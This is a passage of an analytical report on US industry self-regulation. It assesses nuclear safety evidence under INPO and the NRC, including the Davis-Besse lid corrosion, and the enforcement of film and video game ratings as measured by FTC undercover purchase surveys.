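The 1980s figures for scrams and output come from Wallace, the former utility executive, who also put automatic scrams in 2011 at zero per plant. Zero may be right for a typical plant, but not for the whole industry. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, on the trade website NukeWorker, lists 779 scrams between 2011 and mid-2026, 464 of them automatic and the rest started by operators. That is about one scram per reactor every two years, still a large improvement on the 1980s. The NRC reported that unplanned shutdowns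 fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007.

The NRC's yearly report on workers' radiation exposure also includes plants' output. Plants ran at 79 percent of capacity in 1994, 72 percent in 1997 and 87 percent in 1999, and the figure has stayed between 92 and 94 percent since 2013. A change in how the NRC measured output explains part of the dip in 1997, but not the 15-point rise over the next two years.

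Closing weak plants explains only a little of that jump, and most of it came from plants that stayed open. The number of reactors in the figures fell from 109 to 104. Even if five average-sized reactors had produced nothing in 1997, leaving them out would have raised that year's figure only to about 75 percent. INPO was nearly twenty years old by then, so the timing points at least as much to owners preparing for competitive electricity markets.

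The fall in radiation dose is partly the same improvement measured again. Workers receive much of their dose during outages, when they open the reactor and do maintenance, so a plant with fewer and shorter outages usually exposes them to less radiation. But plants also got better at protecting each worker. Between 1994 and 2024, the number of workers per reactor with a measurable dose fell by 28 percent, while their average dose fell by about two-thirds.

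### Why the lack of accidents proves little

The Three Mile Island accident is the only core melt at a US commercial reactor of the water-cooled kind that utilities run today. Wallace counts about 400 reactor-years of industry experience before the accident (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). The total is now roughly 5,000, including 3,149 in the NRC's tables for 1994 to 2024. Most of the rest fall between the accident and 1994.

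One accident near the start and none since looks like a sign of progress. But suppose the risk per reactor-year had never changed. The one accident would then have been equally likely to fall in any of the 5,000 reactor-years, and the probability of its falling in the first 400 would be:

400 ÷ 5,000 = 0.08, or 8 percent

Researchers usually want a probability below 5 percent before they rule out chance. Even 8 percent makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because people thought of this test only after seeing that the accident came early.

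The absence of core melts since 1979 doesn't settle the matter either, because it is consistent with a risk that few people would call safe. If the probability of a core melt is *r* per reactor-year, the probability of having none in 4,600 reactor-years is about e^(−4,600*r*). This stays above 5 percent for any *r* up to about 1 in 1,500. With 95 reactors, that rate would mean a core melt roughly every 16 years.

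This record is hard to compare with the rate before the accident, because a single event in 400 reactor-years is very little evidence of the underlying rate. If the true rate was 1 in 400, the industry should have had 11 or 12 more core melts by now. But one accident in 400 reactor-years is also consistent, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true rate as low as 1 in 16,000. At that rate, the industry had about a 75 percent chance of no further accidents even without improving.

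### What the near misses show

Near misses happen often enough to show more clearly whether plants became safer. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began using the reports that plants file when something goes wrong to estimate how close each event came to damaging the core. If an emergency generator turns out to have been broken for three months, for example, analysts estimate how much that raised the probability of core damage during those months. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the probability is at least about 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

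The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists 57 significant precursors between 1969 and 2023. It leaves out the Three Mile Island accident because that event damaged the core. If the risk had never changed, about five of the 57 (8 percent) would have happened before the accident. In fact 36 did, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

The decline continued afterward. There were 11 significant precursors between the accident and the end of 1981, six in the next eight years, three in the 1990s, and one since then.

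The estimated probabilities show a similar decline. They add up to about 0.96 for the 36 events before the accident and 0.11 for the 21 after it, even though the later period covers more than ten times as many reactor-years. Two events make up most of the earlier total. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which started when an engineer used a candle to check for air leaks, contributed 0.4. A 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, which left a steam generator dry, contributed 0.3. Without those two, the earlier total drops to about 0.26, which is still a far higher rate per reactor-year than in the later period.

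These estimates are rough. The simpler calculations the NRC used until 1992 may have overstated the severity of some older events. But its early screening missed many less serious equipment failures, so it probably undercounted ordinary precursors in the 1970s and 1980s.

Progress has also leveled off. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors of all sizes from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, but finds no significant trend within the decade. Emergency diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, matching the highest three-year total on record. The NRC reasonably takes the flat trend as a sign that its oversight still works, but the data end before the inspection cuts of 2026.

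### Why INPO's share is hard to measure

The near misses show that plants became safer, but not why. In 1980 the NRC introduced an action plan that emphasized better control rooms and more training. According to The Nation, it also hired 146 inspectors. In 1984 it began requiring plants to report every event that called on their emergency safety systems, and later in the decade it kept several plants closed for years.

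INPO's effect on safety is hard to separate from other causes. Training is one example. US utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, and their training staff grew eightfold in a decade. INPO accredited the training programs, but the NRC had also ordered improvements, and Congress was pressing the NRC to do more. Operators were also gaining experience, which would have helped even if the rules hadn't changed.

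Every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no similar plants outside INPO to compare with its members. Such a comparison would be the best way to isolate INPO's effect, much as Hausman compared plants that were sold with plants that were not.

People who know the industry well disagree about who deserves the credit. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's work made today's level of safety possible, while The Nation gives more credit to anti-nuclear activists and the regulators they pushed. In *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, Rust and Rothwell (1995) treat the Three Mile Island accident as a natural experiment in government regulation, meaning a sudden change that lets researchers compare behavior before and after. They attribute the change in behavior to stricter NRC rules and to state commissions that refused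 to let utilities recover some of their costs. But INPO was founded within months of the accident, so a before-and-after comparison would also include INPO's effect.

### The study of outages at 47 plants

*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), the most careful statistical study of the period, examined how the risk of an unplanned outage changed between 1976 and 1991. It followed 47 large reactors that were already in commercial operation before 1976 and divided their histories into 5,349 "spells", each running from a reactor's startup to its next shutdown. More than 70 percent of unplanned outages began with a scram, which puts heavy stress on equipment and can lead to further failures.

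The study's figures work out to about 7.5 unplanned outages per reactor per year in 1976–79, 5.0 in 1980–85 and 2.8 in 1986–91. Comparing these counts alone would be misleading, because reactors spent more time out of service after the accident, and a reactor that is already off can't have an unplanned outage. A reactor's risk of an unplanned outage also depends on how long it has been running and how recently it had major maintenance.

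David and colleagues dealt with this by using a Cox proportional hazards model, a method also common in medical research on survival times. The "hazard" is the risk that a reactor still running after *t* days will have an unplanned outage at that moment. In simplified form, the model is:

hazard = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx)

Here h₀(t) is the pattern of risk over time that all the reactors share. The term *a* has a separate value for each reactor in each of the three periods and shows whether its risk was high or low. The term *bx* adjusts for the time since refueling, the length of the previous outage, and whether the reactor was in its first year. If a spell ended in a planned outage, the model counts the days the reactor ran without trouble but doesn't treat the shutdown as a failure.

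The average hazard of an unplanned outage was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than before the accident, and 49 percent lower in 1986–91 (95 percent confidence interval, 44 to 54 percent). A reactor that had a 2 percent chance of an unplanned outage on a given day before the accident would have had about a 1 percent chance in 1986–91.

Twenty-seven of the 47 reactors improved by a statistically significant amount, and none got significantly worse. Of the 15 that had been riskiest before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 least risky. Peach Bottom's two reactors did not improve significantly.

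David and colleagues give two reasons to think that the reforms mattered:

- **The improvement sped up.** Plants usually learn fastest when they are new. These plants improved most in 1986–91, when many were in their second decade and the reforms had had time to work.
- **The worst plants improved most.** Both INPO and the NRC wanted fewer scrams and had good reason to concentrate on the plants that had the most.

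The first reason is stronger. The second could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. David and colleagues reply that the best plants should then have gotten worse, and they didn't. But improvement across all plants could have masked a decline at the best ones. Regression to the mean can't explain the fall in the average, though, because the researchers didn't choose these plants for their bad records.

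Another possibility is that operators made their plants look better by setting the automatic shutdown systems to tolerate more abnormal conditions. David and colleagues think this unlikely because the NRC was watching closely. Some plants did adjust their settings after installing more accurate instruments, but this reduced false alarms, and avoiding unnecessary scrams also improves safety.

None of this evidence separates INPO's effect from the NRC's, because the study compares periods and both bodies were active in the later two. The study's abstract describes the reforms as "NRC-led", but the results would look the same if INPO had been responsible for most of the effect.

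At ten of the 11 sites with more than one reactor in the study, the reactors had similar levels of risk and changed in similar ways. Reactors of similar size, age and make could perform very differently under different utilities. Differences in construction may explain some of this, but good management probably mattered too. This fits INPO's approach particularly well, because INPO judges management much more directly than the NRC does.

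INPO could help settle the question by giving researchers its old grades and inspection dates. They could then check whether plants improved after a harsh INPO report in years when the NRC had taken no special action against them. This would be much more informative than comparing whole periods, though still imperfect, because INPO gave harsh reports to plants that already had problems.

Fewer outages also saved money. The 27 reactors that improved significantly lost a combined 125 fewer days of operation a year to unplanned outages, which David and colleagues value at $48 million a year in replacement electricity. INPO's 1985 budget was $44 million. Utilities spent far more than that on training and equipment, so these savings don't show that the reforms paid for themselves, but they do suggest a commercial reason executives might have supported INPO.

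The study also contains a good reason not to rely too heavily on outages as a measure of safety. Before the accident, the reactor with the lowest risk of an unplanned outage was Three Mile Island's Unit 1, the twin of the reactor that melted. Unit 1 had the same valve flaw, but the flaw had not raised its outage rate.

### What the MIT model adds

For a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) built a computer model of how information moves through the industry and how INPO operates, then connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. According to Camacho, the results showed that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output.

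This is weaker evidence than it sounds. In this kind of simulation, the researcher writes equations for how one thing affects another, such as how quickly a plant fixes a fault after hearing about it from elsewhere, and a computer calculates what they imply over many years. If the researcher assumes that shared lessons prevent failures, a simulated industry with INPO will have fewer failures. Khan's model can show that INPO's methods could plausibly improve both safety and output, but not how much they improved either in real plants.

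### Davis-Besse: the hole in the reactor lid

INPO's most serious known failure came at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a long history of trouble. The 1977 incident there foreshadowed Three Mile Island, and the plant accounts for seven of the 57 significant precursors on the NRC's list, more than any other. In June 1985 it lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, and an operator's mistake then cut off the emergency supply. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 1 in 100.

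The next incident, at Davis-Besse, developed slowly. The control rods enter the reactor through metal tubes, called nozzles, in the lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some nozzles cracked, and water leaked onto the top of the lid and evaporated, leaving boric acid that ate into the lid's carbon steel.

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing the nozzles found a cavity that covered 20 to 30 square inches and went all the way through 6.63 inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to withstand the pressure, still held in the cooling water. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says the workers found the cavity by chance.

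If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through its lid, and operators could not have stopped the leak by closing a valve. The emergency cooling might also have failed, because debris could have blocked the sump that supplied its pumps. The NRC later estimated that these and other faults had together raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. One more core melt would have changed the rare-accident calculation. If two accidents occur at random among 5,000 reactor-years, the chance that at least one falls in the first 400 is about 15 percent.

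### What the NRC and INPO missed

There had been many warning signs. Boric acid and particles of corroded metal had clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and boric acid had built up on the fins of air coolers and left large deposits on the lid itself. An NRC brochure, *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, reports that an agency task force judged the damage preventable.

The NRC already knew about both parts of the problem. It had warned owners in 1988 that leaking boric acid could corrode carbon steel. In August 2001, after other plants found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, it asked owners about theirs and wanted the plants most at risk to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until the plant's next refueling outage. NRC staff prepared an order to shut the plant down, then dropped it and let the reactor run until mid-February.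 The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, attacked that decision as a missed opportunity in a presentation to the commissioners, *Davis-Besse* (2003).

Congress's investigators at the GAO also criticized the risk estimate behind the delay. They found that NRC inspectors at the plant had known about some of the warning signs but had not understood what they meant. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it had asked fewer questions.

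INPO's opinion of the plant before 2002 remains confidential. But the corrosion took years to develop, and INPO inspects plants regularly, so its teams must have visited while it was under way. They either missed it or failed to get the company to act.

The task force's first explanation was that the NRC, the plant and the industry had not properly reviewed and followed up relevant experience from elsewhere. This counts especially against INPO, because the industry had created it largely to do that job. The same weakness had already shown up at this plant in 1977.

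The danger would not have shown up in the usual performance figures. The reactor kept running while its lid corroded, so the damage caused no scrams, and every week the company put off the inspection added to the plant's output.

### What changed afterward

The Davis-Besse plant stayed closed until 2004. The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and a panel of senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency then reviewed 20 outside assessments of the plant, and was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organizational problems behind the damage.

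INPO sent every plant a report on the corrosion. In 2003, the industry also began a joint program on the reliability of reactor materials, according to NEI's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants*. INPO published principles for a strong safety culture in 2004, according to Reliabilityweb.

The NRC recorded no significant precursors in the 2,103 reactor-years from 2003 to 2023. The 1990s had three in about 1,100 reactor-years. That rate would have produced about six from 2003 to 2023, and the chance of none would have been around 0.3 percent. Three events are too few to give a reliable rate, but the lack of precursors is still better evidence of improvement than the absence of another core melt. As in the 1980s, INPO and the NRC had both changed what they were doing, so the figures cannot show which of them caused the improvement.

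## Film and video game ratings: rules enforced by cinemas, shops and console makers

The effect of self-regulation is easier to isolate in film and video game ratings than in INPO's work, because no US government agency rates films or games. For more than a decade, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also tested whether the ratings were enforced by sending teenagers to try to buy items rated for older customers. Neither industry faces a threat like a reactor accident. Their rules depend instead on gatekeepers, the firms that control access to customers and can refuse unapproved products.

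### The Production Code

In 1915 the Supreme Court ruled that free speech protections did not cover films, which left states free to censor them before release. In 1921 legislators in 37 states introduced almost a hundred censorship bills, which could have forced studios to cut a different version of each film for each state. The next year the studios hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to run a new trade association and repair the industry's image. In *Show Stoppers*, Koppes treats the censorship office that grew out of this effort as a business tool that kept order in Hollywood and fended off government control.

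Hollywood's self-regulation achieved little for years. In 1930 the studios adopted the Production Code, a set of rules against nudity, profanity, sympathetic portrayals of criminals and much else. Jason Joy, who had to apply it, reviewed about 500 films a year with a small staff and could only try to persuade studios to make cuts. If a studio appealed, the studios themselves made the final decision. Racy films sold well during the Depression, so producers kept making them.

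In 1934 a Catholic campaign, the National Legion of Decency, asked churchgoers to sign a pledge to stay away from indecent films. The magazine Reason describes campaigners handing the pledge to people in line outside cinemas, and *Variety* warned that half of the country's 20 million Catholics had probably enlisted. That summer the trade association set up a stricter office under Joseph Breen, a Catholic who had worked in public relations. *Censorship and Self-Regulation* reports that the association's member distributors agreed to submit scripts and finished films to Breen and to release nothing without a seal of approval.

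The seal mattered because the studios owned so many cinemas. EBSCO's *Antitrust Rulings Force Film Studios to Divest Theaters* reports that in the 1930s five companies owned 70 percent of the first-run cinemas, where new films opened, in cities of more than 100,000 people. An outsider could make a film without a seal but would struggle to show it in most big cities. Breen enforced much the same rules as Joy, but unlike Joy, he could keep a film out of cinemas.

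His office also used that power to stop Warner Bros. from making a film about Nazi concentration camps, citing the Code's rule against showing other countries' institutions in a bad light. A gatekeeper makes an industry's bad rules effective as well as its good ones.

In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that the big studios could no longer control the cinemas in their distribution system. *The Decline of the Code* explains that this let independent and foreign films open in first-run cinemas without a seal. Four years later the court gave films First Amendment protection, which made government censorship a much weaker threat. United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal in 1953, and *Some Like It Hot* was a hit without one in 1959. Columbia had promised not to distribute unapproved films, so it bought a company that had made no such promise. In 1966 MGM released *Blowup* through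 a company it had set up for the purpose.

Television and changing tastes also hurt the Code, so the court rulings don't fully explain its decline. But the Code was weak both before cinemas began enforcing it and after they stopped.

### How a film gets its rating

In April 1968 two more Supreme Court rulings revived the threat of censorship. The court upheld a New York law against selling sexual magazines to minors. It also struck down a Dallas film ordinance as too vague, but accepted that a city could restrict which films children saw if it wrote clearer rules. According to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2000), the studios and cinema owners created a national rating system in 1968 to keep local censorship boards from multiplying.

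The new system lets filmmakers include almost anything and warns parents about it, whereas Breen had told filmmakers what to leave out. A G rating means a film suits all ages, PG suggests parental guidance, and PG-13 is a stronger warning to parents of children under 13. Cinemas are supposed to admit children under 17 to an R-rated film only with a parent or guardian, and nobody aged 17 or under to an NC-17 film.

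The details are in the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020). Members of the association, which include the major studios, must submit every film they intend to show in US cinemas. Other companies can choose whether to submit a film, and can release it unrated if they dislike the result. The process has four steps:

1. The producer pays a fee, which depends partly on what the film cost to make, and submits the finished film.
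2. A group of raters watches it, and each fills in a preliminary ballot.
3. The raters discuss the film, agree on a rating, and write final ballots giving their reasons.
4. The producer accepts the rating, edits the film and tries again, or appeals.

Raters must be parents with no other ties to the entertainment industry. They must have a child between five and 15 when they start, and they serve for up to seven years. Their job is to guess the rating most American parents would choose.

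Some of the thresholds are precise. Any drug use normally requires at least a PG-13. One harsh sexual swearword used as an expletive also requires at least a PG-13, and a second requires an R unless two-thirds of the raters think most parents would accept a PG-13. The rule on violence leaves more to judgment. A PG-13 film generally can't contain violence that is both realistic and either extreme or persistent.

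Appeals go to a board drawn mainly from studios and cinema chains, which can overturn a rating only if two-thirds of those voting find it "clearly erroneous". The Motion Picture Association's *CARA Appeals Board Upholds R Rating for the 430 Movie* (2024) reports that the rating board handles 500 to 600 films a year and that usually fewer than five ratings, or under 1 percent, are appealed. Most unhappy producers edit the film instead. *Movie Rating*, an encyclopedia entry, describes directors who put extra gore into the first version so that they have something to cut. Under the association's rules, the head of the rating board can space out repeat screenings so that raters do not get used to the content.

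The association registered its rating symbols as trademarks, so a distributor that puts one on a film without the association's approval is breaking the law. The association had never registered the old X rating, so pornographers were able to adopt it, and in 1990 the association had to replace it with NC-17. If a distributor breaks the rules, the association can revoke a film's rating or suspend the distributor from the system for up to 90 days.

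A film's rating doesn't itself stop a 14-year-old from buying a ticket, and no federal law does either, so enforcement depends on whoever is working at the box office.

### How the game industry got a rating board

In December 1993 and March 1994, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which the winner of a fight could tear out the loser's heart. Between the two hearings, Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings. The bill would have given the industry a year to produce an adequate system before the commission could impose one.

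In 1994, without waiting for Congress to vote on the bill, game companies formed a trade association that created and paid for the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). The bill never passed.

Film raters can watch a whole film in an afternoon, but a game may take dozens of hours to finish and play out differently each time. The ESRB therefore relies on publishers to disclose what their games contain. The publisher fills in a detailed questionnaire and sends the ESRB a recording that shows typical play and the game's most extreme violence, sex and language. At least three trained raters watch the recording and agree on a rating. *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance*, given to the Senate, describes the raters at the time as part-timers who attended one session of two or three hours a week. Game Developer, a trade publication, describes them as full-time employees.

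The main ratings are E for everyone, T for players aged 13 and over, M for 17 and over, and AO for adults only. The raters do not play a game before rating it. Staff play boxed games after release, usually for four or five hours, according to a conversation the ESRB published. For a game that takes 50 hours to finish, that is at most a tenth of it.

A publisher could be tempted not to disclose some of a game's content to the ESRB. The ESRB can fine a publisher up to $1 million for this, but that is only 1 percent of sales for a game that brings in $100 million. Losing access to customers is a far more serious threat. Games for a console need its maker's approval, and the big console makers require a rating and refuse games rated Adults Only. Most large shops do the same. From 2017, even small companies that sell boxed games only online had to get ratings, according to one such company quoted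 by the gaming site Goomba Stomp.

*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* tested the rating system in 2005. Its makers had left a disabled sex scene in the game's files, and a programmer outside the company released a modification that unlocked it. The ESRB then changed the rating from M to AO. This raised the recommended age by only one year, from 17 to 18, but major chains pulled the game from their shelves, and the publisher produced a new version without the scene. The raters and play-testers had missed the scene, much as INPO's inspectors had missed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. But once someone else found it, the shops acted within days, without an order from a regulator.

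### Sending in teenagers

The FTC began its investigation after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, when President Clinton asked whether companies were marketing violent entertainment to children. It found that studios had aimed 35 of the 44 violent R-rated films it studied at children under 17, and that publishers had done the same with 83 of 118 violent M-rated games. One marketing plan gave a game's audience as 17 to 34 because of the rating, but added that "the true target is males 12-34". Leibowitz recalled in *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz on the Commission's Sixth Follow-up Report* that the findings disturbed even some of the companies' executives.

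The FTC also tested whether cinemas and shops were enforcing the ratings. A contractor recruited 13- to 16-year-olds around the country to try to buy R-rated tickets, M-rated games and other restricted products. According to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), a parent drove the teenager to an assigned cinema or shop and stayed out of the way. The teenager tried to buy the product, then filled in a questionnaire about whether the cashier had asked their age. Those who succeeded sent in the receipt, and those who failed usually bought something else to prove they had been there. That year's survey covered 1,250 visits, 250 for each of five types of product.

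The table gives the percentage of teenagers who managed to buy each product. The FTC published the 2012 results in 2013.

| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated film tickets | R-rated DVDs | CDs labeled explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | not tested | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 48 | not tested | 90 |
| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 81 | 83 |
| 2006 | 42 | 39 | 71 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 47 | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 28 | 54 | 72 |
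| 2010–11 | 13 | 33 | 38 | 64 |
| 2012 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 47 |

With 250 visits per product, figures like these are accurate to within about five or six percentage points, so small changes mean little. The fall in game sales from 85 percent to 13 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

A change in method may have exaggerated part of the fall in sales to teenagers. Until 2006 the teenagers went to the nearest cinema or shop, but from 2008 the FTC spread the visits among chains by market share. If big chains check ages more carefully than small shops, this would have made enforcement look better. But the share of teenagers able to buy games had already halved by 2006. The method also changed for film tickets, yet the share able to buy those fell only from 39 to 35 percent between 2006 and 2008, while the share for games fell from 42 to 20.

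The surveys measured what teenagers could buy, not what they saw or played. A teenager who cannot get a ticket to an R-rated film can buy one for a PG film and walk into the R-rated one, and the FTC found in 2000 that children had various strategies of this kind. A teenager who cannot buy a game can have an older brother buy it.

### Why games overtook films

Target and Best Buy each enforced game ratings more strictly than film ratings, so differences between companies can't explain the gap. In 2009 Target sold an M-rated game to 11 percent of the teenagers who tried to buy one, an R-rated DVD to 65 percent, and an explicit CD to 82 percent. In 2012, according to the FTC, it refused all 37 who tried to buy a game but sold DVDs to about half. Best Buy turned away 80 percent of underage game buyers but only 38 percent of those who wanted an R-rated DVD (FTC, 2008).

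Game retailers probably enforced age ratings better than DVD retailers because the two industries applied their rules differently in shops. All eight game retailers that the FTC questioned in 2009 had a policy against selling M-rated games to children, and at seven of them the cash register prompted the cashier to ask for identification. Most belonged to an ESRB council that sent in its own undercover shoppers twice a year. Only three of the seven DVD retailers had a policy on R-rated films. Kmart had one and still sold R-rated DVDs to 58 percent of the teenagers who tried to buy them, so a policy alone was not enough.

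The FTC's results also provide a rare check on an industry's figures about itself. In November 2008, the ESRB's own shoppers found that its council members had turned away 80 percent of children, the same rate the FTC found in 2008 and 2009.

The FTC also named the chains. In 2009 it reported that Toys "R" Us had sold M-rated games to 44 percent of teenage test shoppers, the worst result of any major game retailer. In the next survey, the figure was 10 percent. The samples were small, roughly eight of 18 teenagers and then three of 31, so luck may have played a part. But a toy company had an obvious reason to dislike the publicity.

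Marketing improved less evenly. By 2009 the FTC found little advertising of M-rated games to children. It judged the game industry's code the strongest of those it studied, partly because the ESRB imposed fines. Film studios had stopped explicitly targeting under-17s with the R-rated films in the sample, but they still promoted PG-13 films heavily to young children and in one case did market research on seven-year-olds.

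These results look better than an earlier review would suggest. Campbell (1999), in *Self-Regulation and the Media*, looked at broadcasting, comic books, advertising, films and games and concluded that self-regulation rarely lives up to the claims made for it. The FTC's first survey, a year later, supported that conclusion. Rating boards had existed for 32 years in film and six in games, but teenagers could still buy an R-rated ticket about half the time and an M-rated game nearly always. Game retailers began to enforce the ratings much better only after the FTC started checking.

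### Are the ratings themselves any good?

Even perfectly enforced ratings can mislead parents if the raters are too lenient. In 2000 the FTC noticed that film raters were describing violence in PG-13 films as "brutal" or "pervasive", much the same words they used for R-rated films. Half of the parents it surveyed thought the film ratings did only a fair or poor job of informing them about violence.

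Studios have an interest in milder ratings, since an R shuts out part of the teenage audience. The appeal rules also favor them, because producers can appeal for a less restrictive rating but nobody can appeal for a stricter one. However, there are so few appeals that overturned ratings can't have lowered the standard much.

Some drift is also by design. Raters try to reflect the current values of most American parents, so if parents become more tolerant of violence, the ratings should become more lenient. It is hard to tell this apart from studios gradually wearing the raters down, because the raters' ballots are confidential, most of their names are secret, and the press can't attend appeals.

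The Motion Picture Association keeps its raters' names secret to protect them from pressure, a reasonable concern when millions of dollars may depend on their decision. NBC DFW, a Texas television station, calls the panel "secretive". The secrecy does less harm here than at INPO because anyone who doubts a PG-13 rating can watch the film, while people living near a reactor can't inspect it to check whether it deserves its grade.

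Critics also complain that the raters are stricter about sex than about violence. The rules partly support them. A second sexual swearword will normally get a film an R, but no number of killings automatically does. The association answers that it reports what parents object to and takes no position on what they should object to. This is a fair defense if the label is meant to inform parents, but a poor one if it is meant to prevent harm. Most of the studies the FTC reviewed in 2000 found a link between violent entertainment and aggression. Saunders, in *Shielding Children from Violent Video Games Through Ratings Offender Lists*, thinks these studies give real cause for concern but notes that courts did not find the link strong enough to justify legal limits on sales.

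Politicians were more hostile to game ratings. *Seeking Truth in Video Game Ratings* (Tocci, 2008) examined the reform bills that US lawmakers proposed between 1999 and 2006 and found a common complaint that raters reviewed games less fully than films. The complaint was accurate, since the raters did not play the games, but it is less clear whether this led to wrong ratings. The Technology Liberation Front, a blog on technology policy, replies that independent reviewers such as Common Sense Media give games largely the same age warnings as the ESRB does. If so, the ESRB is probably not much too lenient.

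Loot boxes, in-game purchases whose contents the player learns only after paying, are a harder case for the ESRB than violence. They earn publishers money, so the interests of parents and publishers conflict more sharply. Critics liken loot boxes to gambling, but the ESRB said in 2017 that it did not consider them gambling. After pressure from a senator, it introduced a label for in-game purchases in 2018, and in 2020 it added a note for games that sell random items. The label tells parents about the feature but does not raise the game's age rating. The government has been tougher in at least one case. In January 2025 the FTC announced a $20 million settlement with the company behind *Genshin Impact*, which agreed not to sell loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent.

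### Ways around the gatekeepers

A rating is much less effective when customers can buy the product somewhere else. A film studio could show the R-rated version of a film in cinemas and then sell an "unrated" DVD with extra material, which outsold the rated version by as much as eight to one. In 2009, teenagers who tried to buy these unrated DVDs succeeded 58 percent of the time.

Gift cards, which a child could buy with cash, left another gap in enforcement. The FTC tried six retailers' websites in 2009, and all six let a customer buy an M-rated game with a gift card. Some asked the customer to confirm their age, but a child could lie.

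Phones were a bigger problem because new companies controlled which games reached players. The ESRB had not rated most mobile games. Apple used its own age ratings, and three large US phone companies offered games with no rating information. The ESRB could not send raters a video of every new app, so in 2011 it introduced an automated process for downloadable console games. It later joined rating bodies from other countries in a shared system, in which a developer answers a questionnaire and receives a rating automatically. Around 2018, Google, Microsoft and Nintendo accepted these ratings, but Apple and Steam, the largest online store for PC games, did not.

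The ESRB can correct a wrong rating in an online store almost at once, whereas a publisher can't easily relabel boxes that shops have already sold. But publishers of boxed games have a contractual duty to follow the ESRB's advertising guidelines, while the ESRB only "strongly" encourages publishers of downloads to follow them.

### After the threat of law faded

In 2005 California passed a law that banned selling or renting certain violent games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. The industry sued, and in June 2011 the Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, ruling that games have the same First Amendment protection as books and films.

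The industry began regulating itself to stop Congress from passing a law, and its enforcement later helped persuade the court that states couldn't pass one either. The court's file includes pages from the FTC's 2009 report showing that retailers turned away 80 percent of underage buyers. The majority cited the FTC's findings and reasoned that the ratings already gave parents most of the control they needed, and that the small remaining gap could not justify restricting speech.

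Shops did not visibly relax after June 2011, which suggests that fear of legislation was not all that kept them in line. Teenagers managed to buy M-rated games 13 percent of the time both in the survey that ended in January 2011 and in the one in spring 2012, when cinemas had their best result yet.

One survey, taken less than a year after the ruling, can't settle the matter. The threat of legislation had also been fading for some time, since courts had rejected earlier laws of the same kind. Game retailers made much of their progress during that time, which suggests that they had other reasons to check ages, such as angry parents and bad publicity from the FTC. Once a shop has programmed its registers to prompt clerks to ask for identification, leaving the prompt in place also takes little effort.

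The 2012 survey appears to be the last that the FTC published. The ESRB still tells parents that shops turn away 87 percent of children, on a page that also cites a parent survey from 2025. The 87 percent figure is more than a decade old and covers games bought in shops, where most people no longer get them.

### Why a label is easier than a safe reactor

A game publisher that skips its rating loses its own sales because the console makers won't accept the game, whereas the harm from skipping some precautions falls mainly on a firm's competitors. The rating system therefore doesn't depend on publishers fearing one another's mistakes the way nuclear utilities do. A gatekeeper can give firms a reason to comply even when they don't share the risk of a catastrophe.

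But gatekeepers need outside pressure to enforce ratings. A shop that turns away a 14-year-old loses a sale, and the teenager may buy the game from a less careful shop. Cinemas faced a Catholic boycott in 1934, and after 2000 shops faced undercover visits from both the FTC and the ESRB. Competing gatekeepers must also be careful about acting together, because agreeing to refuse a product can break antitrust law. The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2000), which Pitofsky presented to a Senate committee, discussed how this applied to the entertainment industry. The Code had relied heavily on the studios' control of cinemas, which the Supreme Court ended on antitrust grounds.

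The gatekeeper's task also has to be simple. A cashier only needs to read a letter on a box, because somebody else has already judged the contents, and every copy of a rated film must match the one the raters saw. A nuclear plant changes with every repair and every new shift supervisor, so one that deserved an INPO rating of 1 in March may not deserve it in December. Mistakes also do much less harm in entertainment. If raters misjudge a film, some children see things their parents would rather they hadn't, and the raters can be stricter next time.

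Above all, a label requires little of the company that makes the product. A studio can keep every violent scene if it accepts an R. The Production Code required changes to the films themselves, and studios and independent producers began to evade it once they had another way to reach audiences. The ratings have already lasted far longer than the Code did, even though the studios no longer control the cinemas as they once did.

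INPO is more like Breen's office in this respect, because it expects utilities to change how they work, often at considerable cost. A gatekeeper would need a lot of leverage to force such changes, as would a cloud provider or an app store that tried to make AI developers safer. INPO's closest equivalent to a console maker is the insurer NEIL, and there is no sign that NEIL used its leverage while Peach Bottom was ignoring INPO's warnings.

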